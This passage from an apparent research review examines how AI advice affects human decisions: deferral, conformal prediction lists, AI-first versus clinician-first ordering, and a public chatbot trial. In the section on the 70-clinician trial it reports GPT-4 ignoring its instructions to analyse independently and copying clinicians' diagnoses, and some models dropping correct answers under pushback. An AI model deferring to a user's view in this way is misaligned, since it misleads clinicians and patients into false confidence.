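| "The model defers to you" | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Deferring removed the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed ones. Clinicians may have read a missing score as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, even though they had to tick a box saying it was not. The conditions with visible scores may also have been more prominent in their minds. In the Serengeti experiment, each image had only one question, so the AI could not hand over only part of a case.

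All the clinicians treated their first three patients without AI, so fatigue or practice could account for some of the difference. Missed treatments rose 13 points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and two points among those who had, but the two groups also differed in age and profession. Researchers who simulate handovers often assume, as DeepMind did in its routing calculations, that people will make the same decisions they would make alone. These results make that assumption doubtful.

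The mix of cases the AI hands over may matter too. *Too Much of the Same* (2026) found in a user study that handing over an unbalanced set could make people less accurate on the majority class. An AI that hands over mainly rare cases could therefore change how people judge common ones.

### Choosing when to show support

A designer can also leave every decision to people and choose only when the AI gives them support. Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I Stay or Should I Show?*, trained a system to make that choice. For each case, it estimates the *value of information*:

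value of information = people's error rate without support − their error rate with it.

If people would be wrong 30% of the time alone and 18% of the time with support, the value of support is the difference, 0.12. The system shows support where this value is highest, up to a fixed limit, and never where support is predicted to do harm. These aren't always the hardest cases, because support can be useless or misleading on a hard case. Estimating the value requires past decisions made both with and without support.

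In earlier data on spotting fraudulent emails, people were right about 79% of the time alone and 76% of the time when they saw the AI's answer on every email. When the researchers applied the system to these data and let it show the AI's answer on up to 30% of emails, accuracy rose to about 81%. They then ran two live experiments with 545 people, who each judged 20 emails or 20 blurred images. Some participants chose when to request support, and the system chose for the others.

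| Task | Accuracy when people chose | Accuracy when the system chose | Followed the AI when people chose | Followed the AI when the system chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 77% | 80% | 93% | 91% |
| Emails | 83% | 82% | 96% | 85% |

The system's advantage on images was statistically significant (p = .025), but the difference on emails could be chance. Accuracy on emails would have been 85% instead of 82% if the AI's answer had been final whenever the system showed it. Giacchetta and colleagues suggest that people are less willing to follow advice they did not ask for. But people who request advice are probably unsure already, and might have followed it even if they hadn't asked. The experiments can't separate these explanations.

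### When advice stops people from looking further

Advice can change what people find out for themselves, even if they respond to it rationally. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, modelled a person who receives free advice, decides how much effort to put into gathering more information, and then acts. They judged the quality of the final decision without subtracting the effort, since a patient, for example, cares about the treatment, not how long the doctor took to choose it.

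They proved that when a question has two possible answers, advice never lowers the average quality of a rational person's decisions, under a broad class of effort costs. The proof depends on showing that a curve similar to *V*(*x*) is always convex. The economists' true-or-false task may therefore have favoured disclosure, although their participants were far from perfectly rational.

When patients can have any of three possible conditions, advice can do harm. In Chen and colleagues' example, 10% of patients are severely ill and gain 3 units of benefit from a treatment, 30% are mildly ill and gain 1, and 60% would lose 3. Without AI, the doctor runs tests, and the average benefit per patient is 0.364. An AI then identifies every severely ill patient but gives no information to distinguish among the others. The doctor treats the severely ill. Treatment would harm two in three of the other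 patients, and further tests are no longer worth the doctor's effort, so they go untreated. The average benefit falls to 0.1 × 3 = 0.300.

The average benefit falls by 17.6%, even though the AI makes no mistakes. The doctor still gains overall, because the effort saved is worth 0.244 per patient and the lost benefit is only 0.064. In a second example, with four types of patient, advice draws attention away from the serious conditions towards a routine one, but average quality falls by only 0.6%.

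These examples show that such harm is possible, but not that it is common. It could also be hard to notice, because the patients harmed are the mildly ill ones whom the doctor no longer tests. A hospital that reviewed only the patients flagged by the AI would find that the doctor had treated all of them correctly.

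## Letting people choose only from a short list: prediction sets

In most of the protocols so far, people could overrule the AI, and they did so too often when it was right and too rarely when it was wrong. A designer can instead have the AI narrow the possible answers to a short list and require the person to choose from it. For this to work, the designer needs to know how often the right answer will be on the list.

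### Building a list with a known error rate

Conformal prediction, which Vovk and colleagues set out in 2005, can turn the output of any classifier into prediction sets. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, describe the common version:

1. Hold out *n* cases with known answers that the model did not see in training.
2. Score how badly the model fits the right answer in each case. A simple score is 1 minus the probability the model gave that answer.
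3. Choose an acceptable error rate, α. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position (*n* + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up. This is the threshold.
4. For a new case, score every possible answer in the same way and list those that score no higher than the threshold.

Suppose a hospital holds out nine scans and accepts that one list in five will miss the right diagnosis, so α is 0.2. The model gave the true diagnoses probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.10. Subtracting each from 1 gives the scores 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.90. The position is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the cutoff is the eighth-lowest score, 0.70. A new scan's list therefore includes every diagnosis to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.30. A scan with cancer at 0.50, scar at 0.35 and infection at 0.15 produces the list "cancer or scar". A scan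 with cancer at 0.92 produces "cancer" alone.

The method guarantees that

probability that the right answer is on the list ≥ 1 − α.

Researchers call this probability *coverage*. The guarantee requires the new case to be *exchangeable* with the held-out ones, meaning that the cases were equally likely to arrive in any order. The new scan's score for its true diagnosis is then equally likely to have any rank among the ten scores. It has an 80% chance of being among the lowest eight, and if it is, it can't exceed the eighth-lowest of the nine held-out scores. The assumption fails if, for example, the hospital buys a new scanner or starts to treat a different group of patients.

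The model doesn't have to be good, or even well calibrated, although a poor model will produce long lists. But the 80% is an average over possible sets of held-out scans as well as over new scans. Actual coverage with a particular held-out set would typically miss the target by about 12 percentage points if the set had nine scans, and by about one point if it had 999.

### How long the list should be

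If people must choose from the list, they can be right only when it contains the right answer, so

accuracy = coverage × chance that the person picks the right answer when it is on the list.

A longer list raises coverage but makes the choice harder. In this invented example, there are 16 possible answers:

| Answers on the list | Coverage | Right answer picked when listed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
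| 1 | 85% | 100% | 85% |
| 2 | 93% | 95% | 88% |
| 4 | 97% | 88% | 85% |
| 16 | 100% | 76% | 76% |

The AI decides if the list has one answer, and the person decides if it has all 16. The best length does at least as well on average as either of them alone, because the designer could choose one of those two lengths. But the designer has to find the best length. The list also limits how many of the AI's errors a person can fix. Here the AI makes 15 errors in 100 cases, and the lists of two contain the right answer in only eight of those 15, so the recovery rate can't exceed 0.53.

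### Compulsory and optional lists

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, tested compulsory lists with 2,751 people, who gave 194,407 answers. They sorted 1,200 distorted photographs into 16 everyday categories, such as dog, oven and truck. People without lists were right 76.0% of the time, and the classifier 84.8%. For each photograph, the researchers collected answers for every list the method could produce with their 120 held-out images, so they could compare all the possible thresholds.

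Some participants could choose only from the list, while others could also select "Other" and pick a category outside it. Those restricted to the list were more accurate at every competitive threshold. In a later paper, the same research group cites this experiment as one in which people with lists outperformed both the classifier and people alone.

An optional list should help when it omits the right answer, because people can still give that answer. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez found that people did this less often than they answered wrongly when the list contained the right answer. This comparison doesn't fully explain the result, since some of those people had picked a wrong answer from the list, which a compulsory list would not have prevented. To measure only the harm from the "Other" option, one would have to count only the people who chose it when the list contained the right answer.

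Testing every threshold separately would take many answers, so the researchers assumed that someone who picks the right answer from a long list would also pick it from any shorter list that still contained it. They could then use each answer to infer what would have happened under at least half of the thresholds not yet examined. With 120 possible thresholds, they would need about seven answers instead of 120. Nobody can check this assumption for an individual, because the same person can't judge the same image afresh with a second list. On average, though, people were more accurate with shorter lists that contained the right answer, except on very easy images. Even when the researchers scrambled answers across all the images to break the assumption, one version of the method found a threshold with accuracy only 3.8% below the best.

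The participants were members of the public looking at everyday objects. The closest medical evidence comes from a Google tool that gives doctors and nurses a list of possible skin conditions. Ayush Jain, David Way and others found in 2021 that it improved diagnoses in one of every eight to ten cases. That result supports showing clinicians a list, but it doesn't establish that they should have to choose from it.

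### When the right answer is missing

A compulsory list can stop a person from giving an answer they know is right. For example, a doctor who recognises an infection may be allowed to choose only "cancer" or "scar". This differs from over-reliance because the AI has not persuaded the doctor of anything.

*Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) defines *counterfactual harm* as an error by someone who would have been right without the system. If shortening a list never causes an error as long as the right answer stays on it, harm occurs exactly when the person would have been right alone and the list omits the right answer. A hospital could then use doctors' past unaided diagnoses to estimate the harm before using the system on anyone.

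Suppose a doctor working alone is right on 760 of 1,000 scans, and the lists omit the right diagnosis on 20 of those 760. Those 20 patients now receive a wrong diagnosis, a harm rate of 2%. If the lists also lead the doctor to the right diagnosis on 140 scans the doctor would have gotten wrong alone, accuracy still rises from 76% to 88%.

The estimate is much less precise if shorter lists help on average but sometimes confuse an individual. Suppose the lists contain the right diagnosis on 210 of the 240 scans that the doctor gets wrong alone. The harm rate could then be anywhere from 2% to 23%, because the upper limit adds those 210 scans to the 20 in the lower limit. Straitouri and colleagues often found a large gap between the limits in their own data.

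Under the stronger assumption, a designer can also cap the average harm. The rule is to choose a threshold for which

(harmful omissions among the held-out cases + 1) ÷ (*n* + 1) ≤ the cap.

With 999 held-out cases and a cap of 1%, the lists can omit the right answer in at most nine cases that people got right alone. In the image data, every restriction caused some harm, and the thresholds with the highest accuracy exceeded a 1% cap, so a hospital would have to give up some accuracy to meet the cap. The cap also treats all errors as equally serious, and one group of patients could have a much higher rate of harm even when the cap is met.

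### What people gain from optional lists

An optional list avoids this harm in principle, and two experiments tested whether it still helps. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) assigned 450 people to one of three tasks: naming an object in a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds, the emotion in a Reddit comment, or the type of thing a name in a sentence referred to. For each task, 50 people had no help, 50 saw the AI's top three answers, and 50 saw a conformal list of varying length. The researchers matched the two kinds of list for coverage and told participants the coverage level.

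| Task | Average length of conformal list | Coverage of conformal list | AI's first choice right | Conformal list against fixed list of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 1.68 | 94.1% | 83.3% | Better (p = .01) |
| Emotions | 2.49 | 91.8% | 67.2% | Better (p = .02) |
| Names | 1.82 | 98.2% | 91.1% | Better (p < .001) |

People with conformal lists also did better than people without help on all three tasks, but the lists did not consistently save time. People with the lists outperformed the AI only on the object task, where people without help also outperformed it. This matches the pooled experiments, in which teams did best when the person was better than the AI.

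The improvement was greatest when the list had a single entry. In a follow-up on emotions, the researchers raised the average list length from 2.49 to 2.77, and accuracy fell from 59.1% to 56.9%. For lists of the same length, people did about equally well in both versions, but the version with longer lists on average had fewer single-entry lists. A single-entry list is much like an ordinary answer that appears only when the AI is confident. No group saw just the AI's first choice, so the experiment can't establish that lists are better than single answers.

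*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) included that comparison. In the study, 600 people each labeled 16 images, choosing from 1,000 categories. They were right 41% of the time without AI, 63% with the AI's first choice and its stated probability, 64% with its top ten choices and their probabilities, and 66% with a conformal prediction set. In every condition, participants could search all the categories.

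These averages depend heavily on the mix of images, which the researchers selected to vary in difficulty. On hard images of a familiar kind, people shown conformal lists averaging eight entries were right 74.2% of the time, compared with 64.5% for those shown the top ten and 55.6% for those shown the first choice. The uncertainty ranges overlapped, however. When the conformal lists averaged 51.5 entries, accuracy fell to 52.8%.

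Twelve of each person's 16 images were unlike those used to train and calibrate the AI, because the researchers had added heavy blur, snow or frost. On the easy ones, conformal lists did worst: people were right 79.5% of the time, compared with 89.6% for those who saw only the AI's first choice. The hard ones gave a different ranking:

| What people saw | Accuracy on hard altered images with shorter lists (average 30 entries) | Accuracy on hard altered images with longer lists (average 91 entries) |
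|---|---|---|
| No AI | 23.6% | 52.2% |
| AI's first choice | 16.9% | 40.9% |
| AI's top ten | 36.3% | 30.1% |
| Conformal list | 45.1% | 51.1% |

The altered images were not exchangeable with the held-out ones, so the coverage guarantee no longer applied. The lists still contained the right answer for 90% of these hard images because they had become so long. But people given 91 entries found the right one in at most 57% of the lists that included it, and did no better than people without AI. A hospital that monitored only coverage might not notice that its lists had stopped helping, so it should monitor their length too.

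### Narrowing what a person may do

*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) applies the compulsory protocol to a series of linked decisions. In its game, a wildfire spreads across a forest of 100 tiles, and at each step the player picks one burning tile to put out. An AI trained on the game scores every burning tile, with the best at 1 and the worst at 0. The player may choose only tiles that score within a set margin of the best. If three tiles score 1.00, 0.93 and 0.60 and the margin is 0.10, the player can choose either of the first two. The AI in effect makes every choice when the margin is 0, and the player can pick any burning tile when it is 1. These lists do not use conformal prediction and have no coverage guarantee.

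The researchers tested dozens of margins with 1,600 people, who played 16,000 games. At the best margin, about 0.1, players' results, measured by how many tiles caught fire, were 29.65% better than those of people playing freely and 2.31% better than the AI's. The AI played much better than unaided people, so this is a rare case of weaker partners improving on a stronger AI. One plausible reason is that the restriction prevented serious mistakes and left people to choose between tiles that the AI rated almost equally.

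The advantage over the AI was statistically significant (p = .01), but the researchers chose the best margin using the same games they used to measure it, which may have exaggerated the gain. Several other margins also beat the AI, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole gain. The researchers call the game a toy task. In a real fire, ruling out an action could be dangerous if the crew knew something the AI did not.

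### What an average guarantee means for one patient

The main objection to conformal lists is that coverage is an average over all cases, whereas a doctor must decide about one. Suppose a hospital's lists contain the right diagnosis on 882 of 900 routine scans but only 68 of 100 scans from patients with old scarring. Overall coverage is the promised 95%, but coverage for patients with scarring is 68%. Hullman and colleagues point out that no method can guarantee a chosen level of coverage for every individual case without assumptions about how the data arise. They also found published work that wrongly describes the ordinary guarantee as personalised.

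A designer can guarantee coverage separately for groups chosen in advance, such as patients with scarring, but this requires more held-out cases and doesn't protect a group that nobody thought to specify. A designer can also check whether coverage varies with the length of the list. Zhang and colleagues found that, on the familiar kind of images, coverage stayed between 94.6% and 97.8% across the ranges of length they reported, so a long list was about as reliable as a short one. Even so, coverage could be poor for a particular kind of image.

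Another reply draws on a result by Kiyani and others, described by Hullman and colleagues. A cautious person who knows only the list and its coverage does best to choose the action whose worst outcome, among the listed possibilities, is least bad. If a list contains melanoma and psoriasis, a cautious doctor should refer the patient to a specialist, because an unnecessary appointment does far less harm than a missed melanoma. But a doctor who wants the best result on average needs to know how likely each diagnosis is, which a plain list doesn't show.

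Theorists are still working out when such rules are justified. *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (2026) looks for the action with the lowest expected loss rather than the lowest worst-case loss. It derives its ideal policies by assuming that coverage holds case by case, then applies them to lists whose coverage holds only on average. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) studies choices between actions, such as treatments, that each have their own list of possible outcomes. It examines what guarantee would justify choosing an action based on the worst outcome in each list.

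With a compulsory list, the designer can largely avoid these questions by measuring how accurate people are at each threshold, and the doctor doesn't have to interpret the guarantee. But this only identifies the threshold that works best on average. A doctor who recognises that a patient belongs to the poorly covered group still can't choose a diagnosis missing from the list. Hullman and colleagues stress that organisations often keep experts involved because they may have information the model lacks, for example from talking to the patient. A compulsory list prevents experts from using that information when it points to an answer the list excludes.

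Newer designs give people more influence over the list or use it differently. In *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), the person proposes a set of possible answers and the AI revises it, with limits on counterfactual harm. A doctor, for example, can put an unusual diagnosis on the list from the start. *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts* (2025) uses the list to choose which of several experts to consult. The lists may also improve. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) cites work in which lists constructed differently made people more accurate than standard conformal lists did.

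## AI first or clinician first: a diagnosis trial with 70 clinicians

Even when people are free to give any answer, a designer can influence them by choosing whether they see the AI's answer before or after forming their own. Either order risks *anchoring*, or leaning towards the first answer, whether it came from the AI or the person. With a chatbot, a doctor who types in an opinion also changes the AI's input.

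### An earlier trial without a clear gain

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 American physicians to diagnose written cases either with their usual resources, such as Google and medical reference sites, or with those resources plus GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, and the estimated difference was 2 percentage points (95% interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone scored 92%, but in only three runs and with a prompt the researchers had refined.

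A review, *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), points out that the interval excludes a large benefit but not a modest one. The trial did not test why physicians failed to match the model they were using. They may have written poor prompts, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions. The same model, GPT-4, helped physicians more in a later trial. According to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* (2026), 92 physicians decided how to manage patients in five written cases, and the model raised their scores by 6.5 points (2.7 to 10.2) and added about two minutes per case.

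### One assistant, two orders

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, reused Goh's cases and scoring to test whether a more structured protocol would do better. The six cases gave real patients' history, examination and laboratory results. Seventy physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, had an hour to complete as many cases as they could. For each case they named three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each one, a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. Two physicians marked each answer out of 19 without knowing where it came from. The final diagnosis and next steps were worth only four of those marks.

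The researchers customised GPT-4 with detailed standing instructions but did not retrain it. They assigned whole online sessions of up to five people, not individuals, to one of two orders:

- AI first: 27 clinicians pasted the case into the chatbot and saw its five diagnoses and seven next steps before they answered. They completed 108 cases.
- AI second: 43 clinicians answered with ordinary resources, then pasted in both the case and their answers. After reading the AI's analysis, they kept or revised what they had written. They completed 146 cases.

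In both groups, the AI could then write a synthesis, a table of the diagnoses with a critique of each and a note of whether the clinician, the AI or both had proposed it. The synthesis was optional when the AI went first. When the AI went second, it was meant to appear automatically, but the AI left it out in 10% of those cases. Clinicians could discuss the case with the AI before submitting a final answer.

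Average scores were 85% with AI first, 82% with AI second and 75% with ordinary resources alone.

| Comparison | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| AI first against ordinary resources | +9.9 (4.7 to 15.0) | Yes |
| AI second against ordinary resources | +6.8 (4.0 to 9.6) | Yes |
| AI first against AI second | +3.0 (−1.7 to 7.6) | No |
| The same, final diagnosis and next steps only | +8.9 (1.1 to 16) | Yes |
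| The same, evidence for and against each diagnosis only | +0.4 (−2.0 to 2.6) | No |

The AI alone averaged 87% across 30 of its answers. (The 90% in the paper's abstract is a rounded median.) Neither group of clinicians with AI beat that average, though the differences were not significant. The trial therefore found augmentation, meaning that clinicians did better with AI than without it, but not complementarity, which would require them to do better than the AI alone.

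The 75% baseline was the score of the AI-second clinicians' own first answers, not a separate group's. No clinicians revised their answers without AI, so some of the 6.8-point gain could have come from reconsidering the case. AI advice also did some harm. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-second clinicians' scores fell in 12 cases after they saw the advice and rose in 52.

The trial was large enough to detect a 10-point difference between the two orders but could easily have missed a smaller one. The 8.9-point advantage for AI first concerns the decisions that matter most to a patient, but it was one of several secondary results. The researchers also used a simple test that treats a clinician's cases as unrelated, which can make a difference look more certain than it is.

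Everett and colleagues credit the customised design for the improvement over the earlier trial, because unaided clinicians scored about the same in both trials, as did the AI alone. That is plausible, but neither trial randomly assigned some clinicians to an ordinary chatbot and others to a customised one. Physicians in the newer trial were also more likely to use generative AI at least weekly (39%, compared with 16% in the earlier one).

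### The AI leaned towards the clinician

The standing instructions told the AI to complete its own analysis before considering the clinician's answers, but the facilitator noticed in the transcripts that it did not always do so. The researchers sampled 29 AI analyses from each group, from two of the six cases, and checked how often the AI's list contained all three of a clinician's initial diagnoses. For both groups, they used the initial diagnoses of the AI-second clinicians, because the AI-first clinicians had given no unaided answers.

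The AI's list contained all three of the clinician's diagnoses in 3% of the sampled cases (1 of 29) when it had not seen the clinician's answers, and in 48% (14 of 29) when it had. Complete overlap in next steps rose from 24% to 52%.

This was a small, unplanned analysis, and GPT-4o judged which items matched. A larger follow-up by some of the same researchers found a similar effect. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, ran GPT-4o on the trial's cases with and without a clinician's reasoning. When the reasoning was included, the share of runs in which at least three diagnoses overlapped rose from 8.3% to 79.4%.

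The trial therefore did not isolate the effect of order on clinicians, because those in the AI-second group probably also saw different advice. The AI scored 87% on analyses it wrote without seeing a clinician's answers, so its accuracy in the AI-second group is unknown.

Copying also makes agreement less informative. In 1,000 hypothetical cases, a clinician is right 70% of the time and an independent AI 80% of the time. The AI is right in 240 of the 300 cases the clinician gets wrong. Both are wrong in the other 60. If they give the same wrong answer in six of those, a diagnosis they agree on is right 99% of the time. If the AI instead copies the clinician in a random half of all cases, it is right in only 120 of the 300 cases the clinician gets wrong. A shared diagnosis is then right only 80% of the time, so a clinician who took agreement as confirmation would be far too confident.

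The effect varies greatly between models. Lopez and colleagues tested 21 versions of eight models on 61 published hospital cases. In one condition, the clinician's notes left out the correct diagnosis and suggested poor next steps. On average, these notes lowered the share of AI lists that included the correct diagnosis by 5.4 percentage points. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o and close to zero for Gemini 3 Pro. Notes from an expert raised the share by 20.4 points, but they contained the correct diagnosis, so copying alone could explain much of that gain.

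Models that resist bad arguments can also reject correct ones. When a simulated clinician argued for a plausible but wrong diagnosis, GPT-4o abandoned a correct one 97% of the time. Versions of GPT-5 that reasoned at length did so only 6% to 7% of the time, but when they were wrong, they accepted a correct argument only about 27% of the time.

### How to keep the two opinions apart

An instruction to ignore the clinician's answer is unreliable while that answer is still in the text the model reads. Software can withhold it instead:

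1. Send the case alone to the AI and save its analysis without showing it.
2. Ask the clinician to record a first answer.
3. Show the clinician the saved analysis.
4. Give both answers to the AI in a new session and ask for a synthesis.

Lopez and colleagues recommend a "model-first" workflow for easily led models, in which the AI gives its analysis before it receives the clinician's reasoning. Hiding that analysis until the clinician has answered would prevent the clinician from anchoring on it. Neither party would then see the other's answer before giving its own, and the hospital would have a record of both answers, which it needs to measure over-reliance.

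The clinician could still influence the AI. In the trial, everyone pasted in the same case description, but in practice a doctor who suspects heart failure may record mainly the findings that fit it. The AI could also shift toward the clinician's view while writing the synthesis, so the screen should keep the AI's original analysis visible.

Other safeguards work even if the AI sees the clinician's view. Misleading notes cut the share of GPT-5's lists with the correct diagnosis from 75.5% to 65.1%, and adding a statement that the clinician was not confident removed this drop. Running the AI 20 times and keeping only the next steps that appeared in more than half of the runs also helped. Across all the models, this reduced the share of the clinician's potentially fatal suggestions that the AI repeated from 32.1% to 5.3%, but it kept only 73.1% of helpful steps. These were simulations, so they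 do not show how real clinicians would respond.

The problem may already affect some doctors. In interviews for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* (2026), trainee general practitioners in Germany typically said they formed their own view and then used a language model to check it. If they include that view in the prompt, the model may just repeat it.

### What changes when people commit first

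In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues studied the effect of showing people an AI's results before or after they gave their own answer, which the AI could not see. Nineteen veterinary radiologists checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings each. Eleven saw the AI's results with the image, and eight saw them only after recording a provisional answer.

Radiologists who saw the AI's results from the start agreed with it on 91% of findings, compared with 89% for those who committed to their own findings first, a small but statistically significant difference. They also accepted more of the findings it flagged (71% against 65%). The gap came mostly from findings that were not critical to the animal's health. Those who committed first changed only 70 of their 10,560 provisional findings, or about 5% of the ones on which they and the AI disagreed.

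For the findings with the most reliable correct answers, the two groups' rates were:

| | Agreement rate | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| AI's results shown immediately | 96% | 62% |
| AI's results shown after a provisional answer | 94% | 66% |

These differences could be due to chance. If we take them at face value, the identity implies that committing first improves accuracy only when the AI is right less than about two-thirds of the time, and this AI was right on 94% of all findings. The order made no clear difference to the time taken, but radiologists who committed first called the AI useful on 17% of images, compared with 36% for the others.

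Other doctors have been much more willing to revise their answers. Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026) used 82 difficult hormone-disorder cases in *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*. Their AI's first choice was right 57% of the time, compared with 35% for junior specialists. When five of these specialists answered alone and then saw a different suggestion from the AI, each corrected between 35% and 47% of their initial errors. Physicians who had the AI's help from the start improved their accuracy by a similar amount, but physicians agreed with the AI more closely when they answered first, the opposite of the veterinary result. Perhaps the specialists knew that these cases were too hard for them, whereas the veterinary radiologists were doing a familiar task. Italian medical studies, described later, also compare simultaneous and delayed advice.

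Committing first does not reliably protect a correct answer either. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), physicians whose unaided answer was right resisted wrong advice 64.6% of the time. Resistance was 92% when the advice had no supporting citation and 35% when it had one. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that pathology experts gave their own first assessment only slightly more weight than the AI's. Time pressure may also matter, since the AI influenced them more when they were hurried.

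### The cost of making people think first

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) provides the best-known evidence for commit-first designs. The researchers asked 199 online workers to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a photographed meal and choose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to either answer first, click to request the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it. The researchers call these last three designs *cognitive forcing functions* because they are meant to make people think before accepting an answer.

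When the AI was wrong, participants who saw its suggestion immediately chose its ingredient 64% of the time and the right one 8% of the time. With a forcing design, they chose the AI's ingredient 48% of the time and the right one 27% of the time, still well below the 49% for people without AI. But overall accuracy was almost the same, at 56% with immediate suggestions and 57% with forcing designs. Since overall accuracy is a weighted average of accuracy when the AI was right and when it was wrong, the forcing designs must have lowered accuracy by about five points when the AI was right. The results for the three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that committing first is best.

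Participants rated the forcing designs as significantly more complex. They also reported slightly less trust in these designs and liked them slightly less, but those differences could be due to chance. More generally, participants who trusted and liked the system more did worse when the AI was wrong. A company that chose its display by user ratings could therefore pick one that makes the AI's errors harder to notice.

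*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) found no sign that the extra effort taught people anything, which might have made it worthwhile. In the experiment, 552 American adults practised checking health claims, some with the AI's answer first and others with the evidence first. Those who returned about eight days later judged new claims without AI. People who had seen the evidence first did no better, and the estimate slightly favoured those who had seen the answer first (p = .052). The groups also differed in whether they committed to an initial answer and in the feedback they saw, so the result can't be attributed to order alone.

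Which clinicians most need protection from seeing the AI's output first may depend on their experience. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) had nine radiologists check 20 brain scans for aneurysms (weak bulges in an artery that can burst), with and without AI, at least four weeks apart. When using AI, the radiologists looked at its marks before the original images, much as AI reads mammograms first in some breast-screening protocols. The AI had put at least one false mark on half of the scans.

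| Experience | Falsely marked spots rated "certainly no aneurysm" without AI | The same spots with AI | Aneurysms found without AI | Aneurysms found with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under one year in neuroradiology | 63% | 23% | 69% | 100% |
| Qualified radiologists | 60% | 47% | 97% | 97% |
| Qualified neuroradiologists | 63% | 63% | 94% | 97% |

AI both helped and hurt the least experienced readers' performance the most. With AI, they found every aneurysm, but they recommended follow-up MRI scans for 21 of the 30 false marks they assessed, compared with nine for the same spots without AI. All three groups read faster with AI. The study didn't test showing the marks after an initial unaided reading, so it can't show whether this would have prevented the extra scans without losing the extra detections.

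In practice, a larger share of marks would be false, because few patients have an aneurysm. If 2% of patients have an aneurysm, and an AI detects 91.2% of those but wrongly marks 16.5% of everyone else, only about one in ten marked patients would have an aneurysm. Committing to an answer first would also not remove the legal pressure to follow up marks. Two of the radiologists said the risk of legal trouble would make them feel obliged to follow up a mark even when they doubted there was an aneurysm.

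## Leaving people to ask the questions: a chatbot trial with the public

In the trial with 70 clinicians, everyone pasted the same case description into the chatbot. A member of the public with a stomach ache has no such text, so they set most of the protocol themselves by deciding what to mention, what to ask next and when to stop. Protocols directed by the user in this way were much rarer than fixed displays in the experiments that Gomez and colleagues reviewed.

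### The Oxford trial

*New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial with 1,298 adults, selected to reflect the UK population. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, including a young man who develops a severe headache after a night out and a new mother who is always breathless and exhausted. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do next, from treating themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Some used a language model (OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+). The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly Google.

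The researchers also gave each model the full scenario directly. The Decoder's *AI's medical skills are stuck behind a human bottleneck* reports most of the scores, and OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) gives the 43% score for next steps.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right next step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
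| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using one of the models | 34.5% at most | 43% |
| People using their usual methods | 47% | No worse than with a model |

People with a chatbot did at least 12 percentage points worse at naming a condition than people without one, although every chatbot alone could do so more than 90% of the time. The chatbots alone chose the right next step only 56% of the time on average, so even if participants had followed them perfectly, 44% of their choices would have been wrong.

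In the accounting identity, the AI's accuracy is fixed, but in a chat it depends on what the person types. A model that is right 95% of the time on a doctor's write-up may be right much less often on a patient's two-sentence description.

### Where the right diagnosis got lost

The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) reports that about half of the mistakes seemed to arise because users left out important symptoms. One participant told the model about severe stomach pains that had lasted an hour, but not where the pain was or how often it came. The model suggested indigestion, but the scenario described gallstones, and the missing details would probably have pointed to them. The proportion is rough because the researchers inspected only 30 conversations by hand (Nature Asia, 2026).

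The advice also varied with how participants described their symptoms. Two participants with the same scenario told GPT-4o about a bad headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o advised one to rest in a dark room and take a painkiller. It advised the other, who added that the headache had come on suddenly and was the worst ever, to go to the emergency room. Bean and colleagues count this among the models' inconsistencies, but the second message contained more information, since a sudden onset is a warning sign of bleeding around the brain. The first answer was still bad, because a stiff neck and sensitivity to light can indicate meningitis even when the headache doesn't come on suddenly.

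The conversations could also go wrong later. Digital Health Insights reports that users sometimes changed the model's answer by adding facts partway through, and that models sometimes focused on irrelevant terms. Users only sometimes managed to redirect them.

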